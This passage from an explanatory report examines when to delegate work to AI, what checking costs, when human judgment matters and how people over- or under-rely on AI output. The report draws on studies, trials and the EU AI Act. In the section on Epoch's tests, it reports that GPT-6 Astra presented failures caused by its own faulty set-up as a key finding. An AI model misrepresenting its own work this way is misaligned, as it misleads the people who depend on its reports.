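The value of c is just as uncertain, because AI errors often look plausible. If the bookkeeper's check caught 40% of bad reports instead of 80%, delegating the high-stakes report would take 582 minutes, almost twice as long as doing it herself. People can also miss obvious problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

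The formula also averages losses over many tasks. That makes sense for errors that someone can correct, but a single irreversible error, such as sending a firm's reserves to the wrong account, may put the firm out of business. Tomašev and colleagues therefore distinguish between reversible work, such as drafting an email, and irreversible actions, such as sending it. A person can often delegate the draft and keep the final step. The AI will make just as many mistakes, but the person can fix them before they do any damage.

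### Why workers with different skills make different choices

An employee who decides how much to check may not bear the full cost of a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort to spend on checking. The task succeeds with probability

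(1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

where w and a are the chances that the worker and the AI get it right on their own, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker's check catches an AI error. A worker who catches an error redoes the task. Workers differ in how quickly they do the task and how well they spot AI errors. Each worker makes the choice that is best for them, given what success, failure and effort are worth to them. Their employer usually has more at stake.

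In this model, it is always best to delegate either every task of a given kind or none. Workers who are poor at checking do the work themselves if they are fast and delegate without checking if they are slow. Those who are good enough at checking delegate and check. Because partial delegation is never best, a small difference in skill can lead two workers to behave very differently.

With the default numbers that Huang and colleagues use, delegation can be good for the worker and bad for the employer. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The employer also loses 0.3 units for each unit of effort the worker spends. Suppose a worker can't spot any AI errors and would spend 3 units of effort doing the task herself. If she delegates, she loses 1.4 units from extra failures but saves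 3 units of effort, so she delegates. Her employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and saves 0.9 from her reduced effort, ending up 1.7 units worse off.

A more accurate AI can leave an employer worse off. For a faster worker who also cannot spot AI errors, the task might take only 1 unit of effort. She does it herself when the AI is right 65% of the time, because delegating would be as bad for her as 1.4 units of effort. If the AI improves to 70%, that figure falls to 0.7, so she delegates, and her employer is 1 unit worse off than before the improvement. Workers who check well become more valuable with AI, including some who were once too slow to meet the employer's standard. Huang and colleagues therefore predict that AI will widen the gap between good and poor checkers, even if everyone behaves rationally and knows how accurate the AI is. When workers overestimate the AI, more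 of them delegate too much. Rewarding visible checking has the opposite effect.

There is little evidence yet on whether real workers behave like this. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician identified every condition correctly in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone was correct in 36.8% of cases. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases are 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate depends on a single X-ray. Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration of how to fit the model, not as a test.

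### Delegating what one cannot check

If people who check poorly tend to delegate too much, one remedy is to delegate only what one can check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, proposes this rule for mathematics students and calls it "let verification set the ceiling". A student cannot safely delegate work they are unable to verify, so the limit varies by student and task.

Osano distinguishes between bounded and unbounded checks. A student who could not have solved an equation can still substitute the AI's answer into it to see whether it works, which is a bounded check. But substitution cannot show whether a population will keep growing exponentially or level off. Judging that takes about as much knowledge as building the model. Osano points out that AI is most useful for these open-ended problems, where its errors are also hardest to see.

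Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar rule, "contract-first decomposition", to agents. A person or agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, they should split the task until each part matches an available check. For example, a manager cannot easily check an analysis of her company's competitors, but she can check a table of their revenues with a link to the source of each figure. She could delegate the table and decide herself which competitor matters most. Splitting the task still leaves some risk, because the table could omit the most important competitor even if every figure in it is right.

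The rule is part of a larger proposal with five requirements. Whoever delegates should keep assessing whether the agent can do the task, instead of relying on its reputation ("dynamic assessment"). They should be able to change course or switch agents partway through ("adaptive execution"), and keep records of who did what ("structural transparency"). The other two requirements concern large networks of agents that delegate tasks to one another. These networks need markets where agents can find work and build a reputation ("scalable market coordination"). They also need limits on each agent's role and permissions, and enough variety that one faulty model does not bring down the rest ("systemic resilience"). Someone supervising a single agent will mostly need the first three requirements and the limits on permissions. The proposal is a design that has not yet been tested.

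One objection to Osano's rule is that people routinely delegate to specialists whose work they cannot check. Patients cannot check a surgeon's technique, and few drivers can inspect a brake repair. If people delegated only what they could check themselves, they would lose much of the benefit of other people's expertise.

The objection is right about the rule as Osano states it. But patients rely on checks by other people, including examiners, licensing bodies and hospitals that track results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as outside auditors and records of past performance. *Verified, not generated* (2026) recommends that a named tutor check a university's AI-written study materials before release, instead of leaving the checking to students. In a large course, one tutor's check serves hundreds of students, so it takes little work per student. The person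 who delegates therefore need not be able to verify the work, as long as someone competent verifies it or has verified enough similar work to know how often it fails.

The comparison between AI and specialists is still weaker than it looks. A surgeon's skills change slowly, and a careless surgeon can lose their career. An AI system's good record supports unchecked delegation only for the same kind of task and the same version of the system. Few people have such a record for the new, open-ended work they would most like to hand over.

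### How much time checking takes

Checking often takes up much of the time that AI appears to save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, used the cost formula with a perfect check. An expert reviews the AI's work and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. According to Lijo, the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and the reviews took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and OpenAI therefore announced that AI was "roughly 100x faster". But graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

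Newer models need fewer corrections, but they do not shorten the review. Even if the AI answered instantly and never failed, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each result would work at most 3.7 times as fast as without AI. The review times came from graders in a study, and people at work may review faster or less carefully. *GDPval* also leaves out the time a colleague or supervisor would spend reviewing a human expert's work, which makes AI look worse.

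The share of time spent on checking varies with the task. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study of programmers in which verification took 22.4% of session time. Research mathematics can require more. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers who used AI to settle an open question about a machine-learning method spent longer reviewing the argument than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities.

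People can save time by checking only part of the output, but they need a way to tell which part. Ahuja estimated what share of an AI's output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the AI gave only its answers, the person had to review everything. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence in each answer, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Having the AI check its own work reduced the share only to 44% and took 2.3 times as long as giving answers alone. For summaries of real company filings, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

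### How users supervise agents in practice

Users of coding agents check individual actions less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

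Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving actions one at a time to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who had bad experiences with automatic approval may have stopped using the product. Interruptions also can't be used to count the errors users caught. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

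Programmers can also supervise loosely because they can test code and usually undo changes. In a separate sample of almost a million agent actions, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, some of whom had accepted an agent's plan without fully understanding it because they could reverse the changes later. The practitioners put more effort into planning when a task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive, which is consistent with the cost formula. But one skipped part of a plan that would have saved 30 minutes of trouble. Lawyers and doctors, who often need as much expertise to check work as to do it, may have to supervise more closely.

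In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual users of Claude Code from approving every action to an automatic check that blocks risky ones. It had found that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. A plan is a single document about what the user wants, and most users can judge that better than a long series of technical commands.

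## Where human judgment is essential

Claude Code users approved nearly every permission request but rejected many of the agent's plans, so their judgment evidently mattered more at some points in the work than at others. People often justify keeping such decisions for themselves by saying that a task "needs human judgment". This can mean that a person would get the answer right more often than the system (accuracy), that the person knows something relevant that the system does not (information), or that the decision belongs to a particular person because it depends on what they want or because they have to answer for it (standing).

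A surgeon might read a scan better than an AI. She might also know that the patient fainted this morning, which nobody has recorded yet. But the patient should decide whether relief from pain is worth the risk of an operation, even if the surgeon and the AI could both predict the choice.

The claims about accuracy and information weaken as systems improve. A better model may read the scan as well as the surgeon, and an agent with access to the records will learn about the fainting once someone types it in. But the patient's standing to decide does not depend on how well the system performs. Even if an AI predicted every patient's choice perfectly, it would only be predicting, and the patient could still change her mind. Her standing gives her the right to choose which decisions to hand over, so she can leave the choice of stitches to the surgeon, just as a manager can let an agent pick meeting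 times.

It helps to know why one is keeping a task rather than delegating it to an AI system. Someone who keeps it because people do it more accurately should be willing to give it up if a fair test shows otherwise, but the test is irrelevant if they keep it because the decision is theirs to make.

### The argument from expertise

Experts who say that AI cannot replace their judgment usually rely on an argument like this one:

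1. The task needs knowledge that the system lacks.
2. Nobody can supply that knowledge to the system.
3. The expert's own judgment on the matter is sound.

If all of this is true, the expert should make the judgment. But people tend to argue that the system lacks knowledge and assume the rest without arguing for it.

Current models still fall short on open-ended work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In its October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

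Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is doubtful that they could have fixed these problems by reviewing their own work.

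In the October round, a model picked the wrong finding. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher who saw so many empty answers would have suspected the set-up first. This is evidence for the claim about accuracy, because GPT-6 Astra had chosen the limit itself and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

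Epoch is one organisation, and some of the gap may reflect its own taste. Taste could explain why it found a chart cluttered, but hardly why an experiment failed to run. The gap is also closing in places. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in work and education, still sees AI falling well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he observes that simple errors and invented facts no longer account for the difference, which makes it harder to describe. This also makes it harder to test whether a task needs human judgment, since a missed priority is more difficult to mark wrong than a false date.

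When an AI system lacks knowledge it needs, someone could often supply it but hasn't tried. A bookkeeper who knows that a supplier changed banks after a merger can tell an agent so in one sentence. Other cases present real obstacles. The fact may not be available until someone phones the supplier, or a duty of confidentiality may forbid sharing it. Explaining everything relevant may take longer than doing the task, or the expert may be unable to put the knowledge into words. The system may also fail to use what it receives. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still crammed too much into its chart, while a human designer with the same task produced a simple one.

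### When an expert's judgment is sound

Experts are least likely to question the premise that their own judgment is sound. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this premise together. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions that an intuitive judgment must meet before anyone should trust it.

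For an expert's intuition to be reliable, the things the expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they sense that an infant has an infection. Infections produce early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen many infants and found out soon afterwards which were ill. Stock-picking does not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

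A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more money over time, so players can learn to make them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

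Years of experience are therefore weak evidence of skill unless the work meets both conditions. An earlier review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. The same person can also be skilled at some tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe that this unevenness is the norm. An expert who is right about AI's weakness in one part of the job may be overconfident about another part that feels just as familiar.

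Experts cannot tell whether their judgment is reliable from how sure they feel. Confidence depends largely on how coherent the available information is, so a coherent story built on poor evidence can feel certain. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of insight about each new candidate was as strong as before.

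An expert's certainty that an AI's answer is wrong is a less useful guide than how often the expert has found out whether such judgments were right. The same is true for people who review AI output. An editor who approves many AI-written summaries but never hears which ones misled readers has little chance to learn which errors to look for.

### Clinicians and simple rules

Even a skilled judge may be less accurate than a simple statistical rule, which takes a few facts about a case, gives each a fixed weight and adds them up. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such rules with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting outcomes ranging from success at college to violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the rules were more accurate in almost every comparison.

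The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had. This weakens the argument from expertise, because it means a person can have information the system lacks and still do worse. Extra knowledge helps only if it predicts the outcome and the person gives it the right weight. Someone who claims that a task needs an expert's tacit knowledge has to show that leaving it out makes the answers worse.

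A later review by Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Statistical methods did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. That is more ties than readers might expect from Meehl's reputation. But a rule that only matches the expert may still be preferable, since it is usually cheaper and anyone can inspect it.

Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, and statistical models of individual clinicians' judgments usually predict more accurately than the clinicians themselves. Rules also make better use of weak cues, which people struggle to notice and apply inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein therefore expect algorithms to clearly outperform people where outcomes are hard to predict. They also expect algorithms to do better where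 outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, experts usually find good cues where they exist and feedback is quick.

None of this automatically favours a language model over a person. Meehl's rules always gave the same answer for the same facts, and their weights came from cases with known outcomes. A language model may give a different answer on a second run, and nobody has fitted it to the outcomes of the user's own cases. Until someone compares its answers with those outcomes, there is no more reason to trust its judgment than an untested expert's. Meehl's evidence suggests a third option that people tend to overlook, in which the expert or the AI records a few facts about each case and a fixed rule combines them.

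Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for using a rule: confidence that it includes the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Few one-off decisions meet these requirements, so there will often be no rule to use. When an algorithm does replace human judgment, Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep watching it in case its performance or its surroundings change.

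### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experimental results from more than 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the stronger of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

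In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

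Both results can hold at once. Suppose a person gets 60% of cases right, the AI gets 80% and the two together get 75%. Working together has raised the person's score by 15 points but lowered the AI's by 5. An experiment that never tests the AI alone will show the gain but not the loss. Most experiments don't test the AI alone, and the comparison with the better partner rests on just 54 experiments. Without eight outliers, the shortfall drops to 0.20 standard deviations, which is still too large to put down to chance.

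The newer studies give little support to the earlier finding that people working with AI outperform the better of the two when the person is stronger. In *AutoAnalysis*, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. If the earlier finding held, a large gain should have appeared where the person was stronger, because the person alone is then the better of the two. Adding AI to strong human judgment may not help much on average.

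Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This suggests that splitting the work is wiser than having both judge everything, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as something to test in further experiments. They tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and studies that split the work may differ in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain in the data.

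Results vary widely around the averages, and a person working with an AI can do better than the AI alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who could question GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o by itself. But the averages show that adding a person to an accurate system does not reliably make it more accurate. If the AI is the better judge and the person adds no new information, the reason for keeping the person has to be their standing.

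In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, published in *The Lancet*, AI and radiologists divided the work of breast cancer screening. The AI scored each scan for risk. Most low-risk scans were then read by one radiologist and high-risk scans by two, with the AI's results to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

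Radiologists still read every scan. The AI changed how many radiologists read each one and directed more of their attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. The trial therefore cannot show how well the AI would have done alone, or how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans and how much from helping radiologists read them.

The detection percentages also need care because they rise when screening finds more cancers, even if some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better sign of dangerous misses. They were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, the trial is strong evidence that halving the number of human readers doesn't have to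 make a medical judgment worse.

### Answering for a decision

Accountability is a reason to involve human judgment in important decisions even when an AI is more accurate. People affected by such a decision can reasonably expect someone to give reasons for it, reconsider it and take responsibility if it was wrong. An AI can produce reasons, but only a person or an organisation can be held accountable for the decision.

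A person can be accountable for decisions without making or reviewing each one. A laboratory director answers for thousands of blood tests that she never sees. She chose the equipment, decided how to check it and can stop using it. Accountability requires someone with control over the process, which may or may not include approving each result.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override or ignore its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,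 training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require human approval of every output, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to hiring systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers should confirm which date applies.

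A serious objection is that human oversight can become a way of assigning blame. Suppose an employer asks a recruiter to review 400 AI rejections in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, cannot see why the AI rejected anyone and has to justify every reversal to her manager. She will reverse few rejections, but her name will be on every decision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

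The objection is right about the recruiter, and it applies to much of what organisations call oversight. The argument from accountability still holds, because it was an argument for having someone with control. The executive who bought the system and set the workload had control, and should answer for the results. If the employer wants the recruiter to share that responsibility, it has to give her enough time and information to disagree with the AI, and the authority to override it. Article 14 covers that authority but sets no minimum time per decision, so an employer could formally comply and still leave her with 72 seconds.

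The employer could test whether her review changes anything by planting a few wrong rejections among the 400. If she misses nearly all of them, it should redesign the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

### Hiring, payments and the main finding of a report

The claims about accuracy, information and standing often give different answers for the same decision, as the table shows.

| Decision | Is the person more accurate? | What might only the person know? | Who has standing? |
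|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | Probably not, when relying on an overall impression | What the team is missing | The employer, who answers to the candidates |
| Whether to approve a payment | No for matching amounts, uncertain for fraud | What the supplier said on the phone | Whoever the firm authorises to release money |
| What to make a report's main finding | Usually, compared with current models | What the readers already know | Whoever commissioned the report |

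Managers' trust in their own sense of people is a weak reason to insist on human judgment in hiring, though it is a common one. Employers learn slowly how the people they hired turned out, and almost never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. Shanteau listed personnel selectors among the experts who perform poorly, and Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were a similar case. Poor human judgment is not evidence that a language model ranks CVs well, so its rankings also need to be checked against later performance.

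The employer is entitled to decide what the job is for and what to value in a candidate. A sensible arrangement is for managers to choose a few criteria, score each candidate on them separately and combine the scores by a fixed rule. An AI could collect the evidence for each score. A manager could still overrule the result, but should have to name a specific fact that the scores left out, such as the loss of the team's only Spanish speaker. A general feeling about the candidate would not be enough. Candidates who challenge a rejection should also have access to someone with the power to reverse it.

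Payment approval combines tasks that call for different treatment. A deterministic tool should check whether an invoice matches an order, because the task is so predictable that a person would mainly add occasional errors. Detecting fraud is harder. A bookkeeper may have handled thousands of invoices but seen only two or three frauds, so her sense that an invoice looks genuine has had little chance to become reliable. Her advantage is that she can get new information. If a supplier's bank details have changed, she can call the number already on file. She could lose this advantage if agents are eventually able to make such calls.

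Even then, the firm would need someone who has the authority to release the money and is accountable for doing so. Asking that person to approve all 200 payments one by one would recreate the recruiter's problem on a smaller scale. It makes more sense for her to set the limits, look closely at changed bank details and unusually large sums, and rely on the tool's matching for the rest.

Humans are probably still more accurate than models at choosing a report's main finding. Epoch's models had trouble with this choice, and GPT-6 Astra's empty answers show how a fault in the method can look like a discovery. A reviewer can guard against that by asking, for each striking result, what mistake in the data or set-up would have produced the same numbers. Better models will probably learn to make this check themselves.

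Someone still has to tell an AI system what a report is for. Suppose the manager with 200 customer complaints learns, correctly, that late delivery is the most common problem but slow refunds lose the company the most customers. If her director is about to choose a new courier, the report should probably lead with deliveries, but if the director is worried about losing customers, it should lead with refunds. The manager can supply this context, and a good model may then pick the same finding she would. But if the director has not yet decided which problem matters more, there is no correct answer for the AI to find. It can set out both findings with the evidence for each, but the director has to choose.

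## Calibrated reliance, monitoring and the loss of skill

A manager who makes the final choice herself still relies on AI for much of the work that leads up to it. To rely on it well, she has to tell the sound parts of its work from the faulty ones. She also has to keep that ability over the next few years, while the AI does most of the work.

### Trust and reliance

Trust differs from reliance, although people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending out an AI's report without checking it. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

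Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of an AI system. A bookkeeper who distrusts an agent's ledger may accept it at the end of the quarter because she has no time to check it. Another may trust the agent but do the work herself because the instructions would take too long to write. An employer therefore can't use a survey of how much employees trust AI to determine how much they check it.

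People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills instead rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the first error "misuse" and the second "disuse". They also use "abuse" for automation that managers introduce without regard for its effect on people's performance. The recruiter with 72 seconds to review each AI rejection would be an example.

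To avoid misuse and disuse, people need to match their trust to what a system can do on each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose an agent gets 90% of routine payments right but only 50% of part-payments, and a bookkeeper handles equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 70% of the time on everything, her trust is correct on average, but she will check the routine payments too much and the part-payments too little. Calibrated reliance needs three properties that Lee and See describe: "calibration", the match between trust and capability; "resolution", the precision with which trust follows differences in capability; and "functional specificity", the variation in trust from one function of a system to another.

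Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The systems they reviewed were older than language models, but Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of one-way AI advice found the same kind of error. Wherever the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

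### From the consultants experiment to "cognitive surrender"

The best-known experiment on misuse of a language model is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the final results, which the researchers published in March 2026.

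One set of tasks involved inventing a product and planning its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half.

The other task, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to fail, was a brand strategy case. Solving it required combining spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 got the numbers right but missed the clues. Consultants answered correctly 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4 alone, and 60% with both GPT-4 and the overview. Many of those using GPT-4 followed a plausible analysis to the wrong conclusion. The overview may have encouraged people to use GPT-4 more without helping them see where it would fail.

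Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. They deliberately picked a task beyond the AI's abilities, so their result does not show how often consultants would meet one, and a current model might well solve the case. The more lasting finding is that experienced professionals, working on something close to their daily job, did not notice that they had crossed the boundary.

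Recent experiments have isolated this effect by controlling when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, not 100. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

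Participants consulted the assistant on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains as accepting AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself.

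The term makes the behaviour sound worse than the results were. Although the assistant was wrong half the time, its users gained about 5 points on average. If the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones had stayed the same, an AI that was right more than 37.5% of the time would have improved people's scores. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave's view that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system could be justified. But people lost points when they followed wrong answers to questions they could have solved themselves. People with high scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, overruled the faulty assistant more often, while those who saw AI as authoritative followed it more.

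### How wording, length and polish affect trust

Users can't see the probabilities inside a language model, so they judge its answers by how the text reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgments with models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

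In the experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the ordinary explanations, the chance that they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, so the models contained information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

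Steyvers and colleagues then varied how the explanations opened ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long they were. People sensibly rated answers as less likely to be right when the model expressed doubt. They also rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be right, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a statement of how sure the model was, a difference small enough to be chance. A user who finds a long answer more convincing than a short one is probably responding to the length.

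Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth and made them better at spotting wrong answers. But the researchers only simulated a system that does this, by keeping the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. The models were also early ones, and they scored only 50% to 63% on the selected questions.

Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which output to doubt helps only if someone can then find the right answer, perhaps by asking a colleague or looking it up.

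The method also depends on how well the model can estimate its chance of being wrong, which has not improved on the open-ended research tasks that Rabanser and colleagues tested. If an agent worded its report on such a task to match its own confidence ratings, the careful wording could mislead people further.

Documents and working programs can look convincing too. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Claude looked for 11 behaviours from Dakan and Feller's framework that are visible in a chat. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

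| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked for artifacts gave more direction but questioned and checked less. This may be because finished-looking work seems to need no further thought. Anthropic offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks than in, say, a legal analysis, since someone designing a web page cares more about how it looks and works. Users may also have checked the work where Anthropic could not see it, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

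The last explanation is especially plausible for code, because running a program is often a better check than asking Claude to explain it. But across the whole sample, people who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times more likely to question Claude's reasoning than those who didn't. Artifact conversations had more refinement, so one would expect more questioning in them, not less. Longer conversations also give people more chances to question Claude, which probably accounts for part of that ratio. The data are correlations from one week of use by people who are likely to be early adopters, so they can't settle whether polish makes people careless.

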